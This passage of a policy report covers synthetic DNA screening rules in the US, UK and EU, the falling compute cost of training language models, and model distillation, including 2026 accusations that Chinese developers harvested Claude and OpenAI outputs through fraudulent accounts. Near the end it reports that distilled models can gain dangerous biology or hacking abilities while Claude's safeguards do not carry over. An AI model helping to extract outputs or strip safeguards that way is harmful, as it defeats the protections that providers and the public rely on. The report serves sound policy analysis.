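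The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

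Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers. The penalties are also more serious. A false statement about compliance can lead to a case under the law against defrauding the government. An offender can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

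The policy still applies only to people who take federal money. A privately funded laboratory can buy from any supplier, and a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to seek certification. Suppliers that serve both groups may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to. A later president could also withdraw the policy without Congress's approval.

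王方 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports what scientists told the journal *Science* about the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt expected the policy to make misuse harder and to give university biosafety officers much more work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that screening was only one defence among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

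Congress could close the gap in coverage. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA, whoever their customers are. According to PolicyRisk, companies would face audits, and civil penalties could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organization. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already asking the sponsors to combine them into one bill for the next Congress.

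### Britain and the European Union

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who uses or supplies synthetic DNA in the country, a wider group than the American policy covers. But the guidance is voluntary, as a minister, Lord Vallance, said in a written answer in February 2026 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). By August the government was reportedly considering a law that would make laboratories verify their customers and report suspicious activity (Internet Info Agency, *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns*, 2026).

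The European Commission has proposed binding rules as part of a wider Biotech Act. According to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, the rules would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesis equipment. In the proposal, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission argues that national screening rules differ or don't exist, which raises companies' costs and weakens prevention.

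| Rule | Force in December 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US framework of 2024 | No longer in force | Researchers with federal life-science funding and, through them, their suppliers |
| US national policy of 2026 | Binding as a condition of funding, with full effect in October 2027 | The same group |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Not law | Companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis machines |
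| UK guidance of 2024 | Voluntary | All users and providers operating in the UK |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposal | Certain high-risk products and benchtop machines |

The only binding rule in the table is a condition on grants in one country. A researcher can avoid it by not taking the grant, though few university biologists could afford to do that.

### Moving the check to the machine

All of these rules work most simply when a customer orders DNA from a company. A benchtop synthesizer lets users make DNA themselves, so there is no order to screen. Many users will keep buying genes for now, but governments have begun to plan for more synthesis in users' own laboratories.

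One option is to check the customer when the machine is sold, much as a company would check someone who ordered DNA. Far fewer companies make synthesizers than there are laboratories that might want one, so the makers could be a useful checkpoint. S. 3741 would treat them as it treats DNA companies, because its "covered providers" include businesses that produce and distribute synthesis equipment, according to BillTrack50's summary of the bill. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had already urged Congress to give the government clearer authority over benchtop machines.

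But a maker that checks only the buyer learns much less than a DNA company, which sees every sequence a customer orders. After that one check, the machine may run for years, with different people using it for different projects. The buyer may also resell it, which is presumably one reason NTI wants the law to cover resellers.

*The machine itself can also do the screening.* The 2024 framework called for manufacturers to build this in, and Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *FAQs* explain that the machine was supposed to compare each sequence with a regularly updated database before making it. The 2026 policy goes further and requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized. NIST will set conditions for limited offline use.

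Sending each sequence to an outside screener before a machine makes the DNA would restore most of what the old checkpoint provided. But a drug company that bought a machine to keep its sequences secret may not want to share them. Encryption could let the screener compare a sequence without reading it. It helps less with doubtful matches, because the person reviewing one has to know something about what matched.

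Delay also bothers users more on a benchtop machine. A customer who expects to wait a week for a gene may hardly notice an extra day of review, but a researcher who bought a machine to have DNA by the next morning will notice, and will be annoyed if a broken internet connection is the cause. The policy's allowance for offline use is meant to address this, but how well it does so depends on conditions that NIST has not yet written.

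Older machines are harder to regulate. Gronvall told *Science* that the policy applies only to new machines, although laboratories already own many older ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but doesn't require them to. Every year without a rule therefore adds machines that a later rule may not cover. Governments didn't have this problem with DNA companies, which could start screening orders at any time.

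A DNA synthesizer uses up its ingredients, so a manufacturer that also sells them could confirm who has the machine each time a customer reorders. Governments found Khan's customers partly through their purchases, though orders for centrifuge parts were much more unusual than orders for laboratory chemicals are. This check would be weakest where many companies sell the same ingredients for ordinary purposes, and it would not reveal which sequences a laboratory was making. It might supplement screening inside the machine but not replace it.

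In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio look beyond DNA suppliers and describe a new programme on contract research companies, automated laboratories, and sellers of biological materials such as live pathogens. They also want better ways to pass warnings to the police, because a customer whose order is merely refused can try again. They still consider synthesis screening worth completing but accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped.

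Sentinel Bio also reports that, as far as it can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. It is recruiting for such jobs, so it has some reason to emphasize the vacancy, but it is also well placed to know. Much policy now assumes that the machines can screen reliably, yet nobody seems to be responsible for making sure that they can.

### Who pays, and which countries take part

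Certification, audits and trained reviewers cost a small company more per order than a large one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture as a risk, because established firms could shape the rules to suit themselves. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues instead that uniform standards would prevent capture and support innovation. It draws partly on interviews with companies and scientists who already favoured legislation, so it is better evidence of why supporters want the rules than of how the rules would affect a reluctant newcomer. Free screening software should reduce these costs, and one open-source tool already exists, but someone still has to review the matches.

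Uneven coverage between countries is the more serious objection. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers are not required to screen, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, often because their governments have not yet taken up the issue. If strict rules in one country only sent business to suppliers elsewhere, they would hurt the careful companies and achieve little.

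Hopkins suggests that trade could spread screening faster than diplomacy. If the United States required screening for all sales to American customers, foreign companies would have to screen or give up those sales. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes a similar argument and describes the American market as the world's largest. For now, the American requirement applies only to customers with federal grants. A broader one should work on foreign companies that export to the United States, but it would give those that sell only at home no reason to screen. American officials faced the same limit when they tried to keep the centrifuge secret in 1960.

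Supporters don't expect complete coverage soon. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a June 2026 roadmap, aims for more than 80 percent of DNA companies and benchtop makers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Its other goals are to keep DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and to keep bad actors uncertain about which companies might let an order through. That uncertainty may deter people, but it makes public oversight harder, because if a government keeps its test results confidential, everyone else has to trust that screening works.

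Governments could monitor DNA synthesis because most customers ordered from a limited number of companies. As customers move to benchtop machines, governments can keep this advantage if they shift the checks to the machines' manufacturers, who also appear to be few. Some people hope to control AI through its specialized chips for a similar reason. For DNA, this approach can work only while building a reliable synthesizer remains much harder than using one, and each machine sold before the rules take effect makes it less effective.

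## Training a language model to a fixed level of ability

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train an AI model to a fixed level of ability, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. Both have been falling for more than a decade, and the cost of the computation is their product, so it has fallen faster than either.

The cost of training the photograph-labelling program fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years, which would make each operation four times cheaper over that period. If the number of operations needed halved every nine months, it would fall by a factor of about 40 over the same period. Together, these rates would cut the cost by a factor of about 160, close to the actual fall.

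Language models have also become cheaper to train. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3 using $4.6 million of computing, the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of that. Mosaic sold training services, so it had a reason to advertise a low price, but its claim implies that the cost fell about threefold a year, which is slightly slower than the rate for labelling photographs.

These prices cover only the computing for one successful run. They leave out salaries, failed attempts and the experiments from which the developers learned what to do. A comparable price for K-25 would omit the purification building that its engineers put up and never used.

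### GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the full version because it feared misuse. Those fears now look exaggerated, but the model is a convenient example because Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has repeatedly trained new models to about the same level of ability and published the code and the cost.

| Run | Hardware | Time | Hourly price | Total |
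|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 Google TPU v3 devices | 168 hours | $256 | $43,000 |
| Karpathy, July 2024 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 24 hours | $28 | $672 |
| Karpathy, January 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 3.04 hours | $24 | $73 |
| Karpathy, March 2026 | 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 1.80 hours | $24 | $43 |

The 2019 total is Karpathy's estimate from rental prices at the time, and the March 2026 total assumes January's hourly price. OpenAI's run took a week on hardware that filled part of a data centre. Each of Karpathy's runs used a single server, which draws about 10 kilowatts.

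His runs all used eight H100s, so they help separate the effect of better chips from that of better methods. Between July 2024 and January 2026, training time fell by a factor of eight, while the server's hourly price fell by only a seventh. Nearly all the saving therefore came from better algorithms, code and data.

That works out at almost fourfold a year, but methods probably didn't improve that fast. Karpathy deliberately kept GPT-2's design in 2024 and dropped it later, and he judged the two runs by slightly different tests. The improvement from January to March 2026 came partly from an AI agent that he left to run experiments for about two days.

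From 2019 to January 2026 the cost fell by a factor of nearly 600, or about 2.5 times a year. If chips kept doubling in value for money every two years, they account for a factor of about 11, and everything else accounts for the remaining factor of about 50, which is less than a doubling each year.

The price of the 2024 run also leaves out the cost of training Llama 3, a much larger model that Meta had already paid for. The run's training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that the compilers chose using Llama 3's ratings. Even a model built from scratch can therefore benefit from somebody else's larger project.

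### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the yearly reduction in the compute needed for a fixed result. Their estimates differ partly because they hold different results fixed.

The most common measure of ability is *pretraining loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Anson Ho and others compared hundreds of language models in 2024 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) converts this to a fall by a factor of 2.83 each year. The research organization Epoch AI gives a rounded yearly factor of three, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

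Pretraining loss leaves out much of what makes a recent model useful. After pretraining, developers improve a model's mathematics, programming and other skills through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Epoch AI notes that the yearly rate would be higher if it included improvements made after pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use test scores instead. Most tests are useful for only a few years, because early models fail almost every question and later ones get nearly everything right. To compare models that never took the same test, Ho and colleagues place models and tests on one scale:

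score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)).

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *α* describes how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, but not the models' training dates or training compute.

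With every model on one scale, they could compare how much compute newer and older models needed to reach the same ability. They estimated that the requirement fell about sixfold a year. A more direct calculation gave estimates from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but they consider it unreliable.

The sixfold estimate is more relevant to governments because it measures ability rather than pretraining loss. But it treats ability as a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images. The compute needed to train a model with a dangerous skill could likewise fall faster or more slowly than the average.

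*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computation required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, in three years it would take about 4 × 10²⁴ if the requirement fell threefold each year, and about 5 × 10²³ if it fell sixfold. If it fell 60-fold each year, the capability would take about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, five times what AlphaFold needed.

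For GPT-2, better methods contributed a reduction of about 50-fold over seven years, far less than even the slower rates would give. A threefold reduction every year would have come to about 2,200-fold over that period, and a sixfold one to about 280,000-fold. Karpathy's project is small, and a company that tried harder might have done better, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

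### Why small training runs may gain less

Some of the gap may come from the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues describe an improvement by the compute it saves. If an old method needs *C* operations to reach some result, the new one needs

*C* / *f*(*C*).

Earlier estimates treated *f* as constant across scales. If *f* grows with *C*, an improvement that saves little in a small training run can save a lot in a large one.

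Researchers trained small language models with and without well-known improvements to measure how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The savings overlapped, so the measured combined gain was 7.9 times, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate measurements.

Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, compared with the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. A 100-fold gain over those eleven years averages about 1.5-fold a year, roughly the rate at which chips improved.

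Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and it replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended that trend to a typical large training run of 2023 and estimate that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

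Another scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. They had followed advice published in 2020 by Jared Kaplan and others to use additional compute mainly to train larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. The correction mattered little for small models, but by 2023 it reduced the compute large developers needed by a factor of about 3.7.

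With these gains included, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total factor of 3,360 at the scale of 2023. The result also helps explain GPT-2's slower fall. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so Karpathy could not gain by switching to one, and the model was too small to benefit much from improvements that work best at large scale.

But the estimates for 2023 assume that a trend measured in tiny models continues over about a millionfold increase in compute. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their totals are sensitive to the trend's exact slope. They also ran no experiments on better training text and left out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2023.

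This work does not rule out small developers catching up on an old capability. If a capability first took 10²⁶ operations, someone who repeats it with a better method gets the saving available at 10²⁶, even if their own run is much smaller. Further improvements of this kind would help less only after the requirement had fallen a long way. The computation needed to repeat a large project may therefore fall quickly at first and then more slowly.

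The measured rate also depends on which older design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger models that all use the same recent design, so no new discovery separates one model from the next. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the design's advantage over an LSTM increases with size, but it doesn't grow at all when compared with ordinary Transformers.

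Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this distortion is small when companies compare their methods every few months. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The company would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model with its 2025 methods, so its 2026 methods look a little over three times as efficient.

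Davidson then considers using the new methods with only the 2025 amount of compute. The old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that result, so the gain is a factor of 2.5. The difference is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two models, whereas estimates that go back to 2012 span a vast increase in compute. Davidson mainly wants to know whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, but the same correction would help judge what small developers can do. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

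### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

Anthropic has now published some data from training at the largest scale. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 advice, released the pretraining losses of its models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records for ability, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

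OpenAI's GPT-4, in 2023, was probably the first model to take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest runs of 2026 would exceed 10²⁷ operations. Most Claude models from 2026 used less than a tenth of that.

Training with 10²⁶ operations still requires a big installation. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so about 29,000 of them would need 100 days to do the work. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 40 megawatts, ten times what Union Carbide expected a small centrifuge plant to use. Newer chips would reduce both the number of chips needed and the power they draw.

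Kaplan attributes the low figure to rapid algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, he thinks a developer might keep up with the leaders without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning.

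Much of a leading developer's computing goes into experiments to find out what works, so its total footprint may keep growing even if individual training runs don't. Someone who later learned the method could skip most of those experiments, just as the later diffusion plants could do without S-50.

Readers quickly debated what Anthropic had disclosed. In the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed to a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. This rules out one explanation, that Anthropic had left most of the work out of the total.

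Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" still allows the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov guessed that the first Fable model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since have cut the number needed by a factor of about three. If so, a developer using those methods would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match it. These are an outsider's guesses, but they show why Anthropic's statement does not establish that anyone can match its best model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

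Kaplan's figures also show that pretraining loss can be a poor measure of ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A yearly rate based on loss would miss the improvement from one Sonnet model to the next and would wrongly place GPT-4.5 ahead of o3.

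Radar Digital reports that, by METR's estimate, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in measured ability has not sped up as much. Researchers disagree about why, and until they know, it is unclear whether the resources needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability have also begun to fall faster.

### Who benefits from cheaper training

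Pilz and colleagues apply the access and performance effects to three kinds of developer. Large investors spend heavily to build the most capable models. Others, such as companies adding AI to their products, can afford substantial training runs but don't try to lead. Individuals and academic groups can afford very little. A new ability spreads from the first group to the last, and by then the large investors can build something better with the same money.

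Pilz and colleagues reach this result by assuming that everyone's spending stays constant, everyone has equal access to better chips and algorithms, and developers can use only models they trained themselves. None of these assumptions holds in practice. Large investors have raised their spending much faster than others and employ many of the best researchers, which widens their lead. Secrecy also widens it, but published weights narrow it by letting developers use models they did not train.

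The leaders' advantage can also shrink when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters and small developers can catch up. The same could happen with a harmful use of AI if a certain level of skill is enough for an attack, because a group that reaches that level gains little from waiting for a stronger model.

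The improvements behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, but they could also increase demand for chips. According to Epoch AI, training the model took about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and it performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI expected developers to buy more chips as a result, because DeepSeek's methods should also work in much larger training runs and make those runs more worthwhile. Some commentators concluded instead that developers would buy fewer chips.

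The history of AI supports Epoch AI's view so far, since spending on computing rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved. But Epoch AI also describes a precedent for a change, in which American spending on computers grew to about 1 percent of the economy by 2000 and then fell back once most people had the machines they wanted. If demand for better AI levelled off in the same way, developers would use more efficient methods to save money, and the largest projects might start to shrink along with the rest. Epoch AI thinks this is less likely if AI can do a large share of human work.

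The assumption of equal access to algorithms now looks especially doubtful. If algorithms account for most of Anthropic's progress, as Kaplan believes, and Anthropic keeps them secret, a rival with the same chips could not yet build the same model. Gundlach and colleagues add that some improvements look unimpressive in small experiments, so a group without much compute may not recognize a good method. Karpathy's savings, by contrast, came largely from openly shared methods. A leak could therefore make a model much cheaper to reproduce almost immediately, even if nobody outside the company had invented anything.

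## Fine-tuning and distillation from an existing model

A developer can avoid most of the cost of training by starting from a model someone else has trained. Fine-tuning and distillation are the two main ways to do this, and developers often combine them.

In *fine-tuning*, a developer trains an existing model further on a fairly small set of examples, such as legal documents or worked solutions to mathematics problems. The model's weights already hold what it learned from a huge amount of text, so the developer skips pretraining. Outsiders mostly fine-tune *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download.

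*Distillation* needs only a stronger model's outputs. The developer collects answers from a *teacher* model and trains a *student* model to give similar ones. This avoids the expense of producing good examples in other ways, such as paying experts to write them or letting a model attempt each problem many times. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that the term once had a stricter meaning, in which the student learned the probability that its teacher gave to every possible next word. Customers of a commercial model usually see only its text, so Lambert thinks "synthetic data" describes the current practice better.

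Most distillation is uncontroversial. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to give customers something faster and cheaper. Academics also distil commercial models for research.

### What the cheap reasoning models cost

In early 2025 several groups showed that they could cheaply turn an ordinary language model into a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made one called s1 from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Training it on 1,000 questions with answers written by Google's Gemini took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At the $3 per chip-hour that Karpathy paid in 2026, that would cost about $21.

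DeepSeek, another Chinese company, used more data to distill its reasoning model R1 into several smaller open-weight models, including the same Qwen model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training set at 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, or 4 billion tokens in all.

Headlines about such models usually leave out the cost of what they started from. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, which gives these estimates at the same chip price:

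| | s1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 800,000 |
| New training | 10¹⁹ operations, $21 | 8 × 10²⁰ operations for one pass through the examples, $1,600 |
| Training the Qwen model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, $7 million | The same |
| Training the teacher | Gemini, not disclosed | R1, 4 × 10²⁴ operations, $8 million |

Alibaba therefore used about 350,000 times as much computing to train Qwen as the s1 group used to fine-tune it. The $21 also excludes the work of choosing 1,000 questions from a collection of about 59,000.

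A model can't learn much mathematics from a thousand examples. Qwen could already solve 84 percent of the problems in MATH, a standard test, before the s1 fine-tuning. The training roughly doubled its score on AIME, a much harder competition, apparently by getting it to use abilities it already had. Spending the same $21 to train a weak model on the same 1,000 examples would probably have achieved much less.

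### The accounting problem

The compute behind R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could be 8 × 10²⁰ operations if one counts only a single pass of new training, or about 7.5 × 10²⁴ if one also counts the original Qwen model and the teacher. The larger figure is almost 10,000 times the smaller.

Epoch AI discussed the problem of counting only pretraining compute in a 2025 article written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind. When European officials drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, so leaving out the rest made little difference. Distillation has made the omission more serious. DistilBERT, an early example, is a small version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's ability but took only 3 percent as much compute to train.

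Rules that count compute typically include what was used to train the student but not the teacher. They differ on whether to include the compute used to generate training data with the teacher. The EU's AI Act counts it, while President Biden's executive order, no longer in force, did not. This compute can be substantial. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating training text with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

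Even a complete total of training compute can be a misleading measure of a model's ability, because some kinds of training improve a model more than others. OpenAI probably made o1 from GPT-4o by adding less than 10 percent to GPT-4o's training compute. The score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48 percent for GPT-4o to 77 percent for o1, partly because o1 spends longer on each answer.

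Adding the teacher's compute to every student's total would instead count the same computation several times, since DeepSeek trained R1 once and distilled several models from it. Whether to include the teacher depends on the purpose of the count. A regulator who wants to guess how capable a student might be should include it, but an inspector who wants to know whether anyone could have noticed the student's training should not, because the teacher's training was already over by then. One server with eight H100s could have made that single pass through DeepSeek's examples in under three days.

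### What a student learns and what it misses

According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from an industry body, distillation passes on a large model's knowledge and abilities "with minimal performance loss". DeepSeek's own results, as Epoch AI reports them, support this only for the larger students:

| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
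| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the largest student has far fewer weights than its teacher, R1, which has 671 billion in total but uses only some of them for each token.

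The smallest student model still solves most of the MATH problems, but it scores 33.8 percent on GPQA, a four-choice test on which guessing would score 25 percent. Part of the difference is that MATH is easier, but small models also seem to have trouble storing facts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. The loss can be hard to see in casual use. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time.

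Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. It also warns that developers may tune distilled models to well-known tests, which would make the models look better than they are.

Reasoning seems to carry over more widely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes research in which a distilled model gained dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the teacher's answers contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, and it has a commercial interest in presenting distillation as dangerous. Still, the finding is plausible, because someone who learns to check their work in mathematics can do the same in other subjects. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not pass to models distilled from it.

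Lambert describes two further limits. Answers from a good teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, so finding out which data helps is a research problem. The best models also now need large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts at the tasks rather than another model's, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing. A developer who distils a reasoning model therefore saves a great deal at the beginning but still needs to do this later stage to compete with the leaders.

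### The 2026 dispute

American AI companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. According to written testimony by Mahmood, OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee in February 2026 accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of doing this. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

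Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

Anthropic's September report accuses seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five. The last column divides each count by the length of the period:

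| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

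These counts overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and gave the customers Claude's answers. It says Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training. Anthropic also says Alibaba used Claude as an assistant for its AI research.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies, adding StepFun to the list. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot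 of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts, all trying to obtain its models' hidden reasoning (Downing, 2026, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

Moonshot gave the fullest reply of the accused companies, after releasing Kimi K3 in July. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, its head of enterprise business, denied rumours that K3 was a distilled copy and credited a new design (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The next day Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Fable, Anthropic's leading public model (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*). Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. *AI experts blast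 US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who saw no evidence for the accusation and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

Xian's joke is a good answer to the claim about Fable. Anthropic's report also gives that claim little support, since it says the requests Moonshot passed on went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different group of Claude models. But the joke doesn't answer the accusation that Moonshot had been collecting Opus's answers since May. Huang's explanation doesn't either, because a company can invent a new design and also train on a competitor's outputs.

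China's commerce ministry has defended the companies. In July it said the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). CSET notes that the ministry denied the distillation while also calling it a widespread practice. After the September advisory, the ministry threatened countermeasures against any sanctions (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

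Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the evidence is mostly in the American companies' private records. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately accused some of the same companies, which makes it more likely that substantial distillation took place but doesn't show how much it helped.

### How much Chinese progress comes from copying

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate whether anything could make up for a tenfold gap in compute spending. Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A method that helps every developer equally would leave the gap unchanged, so Epoch AI looked for advantages that favour developers with less compute.

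According to the paper, companies with few chips probably don't get such an advantage from their own research. The shortage pushes them to be economical, and DeepSeek has produced notable ideas. But richer companies can run more experiments, pay junior researchers about twice as much, and gain more from discoveries that work best at large scale.

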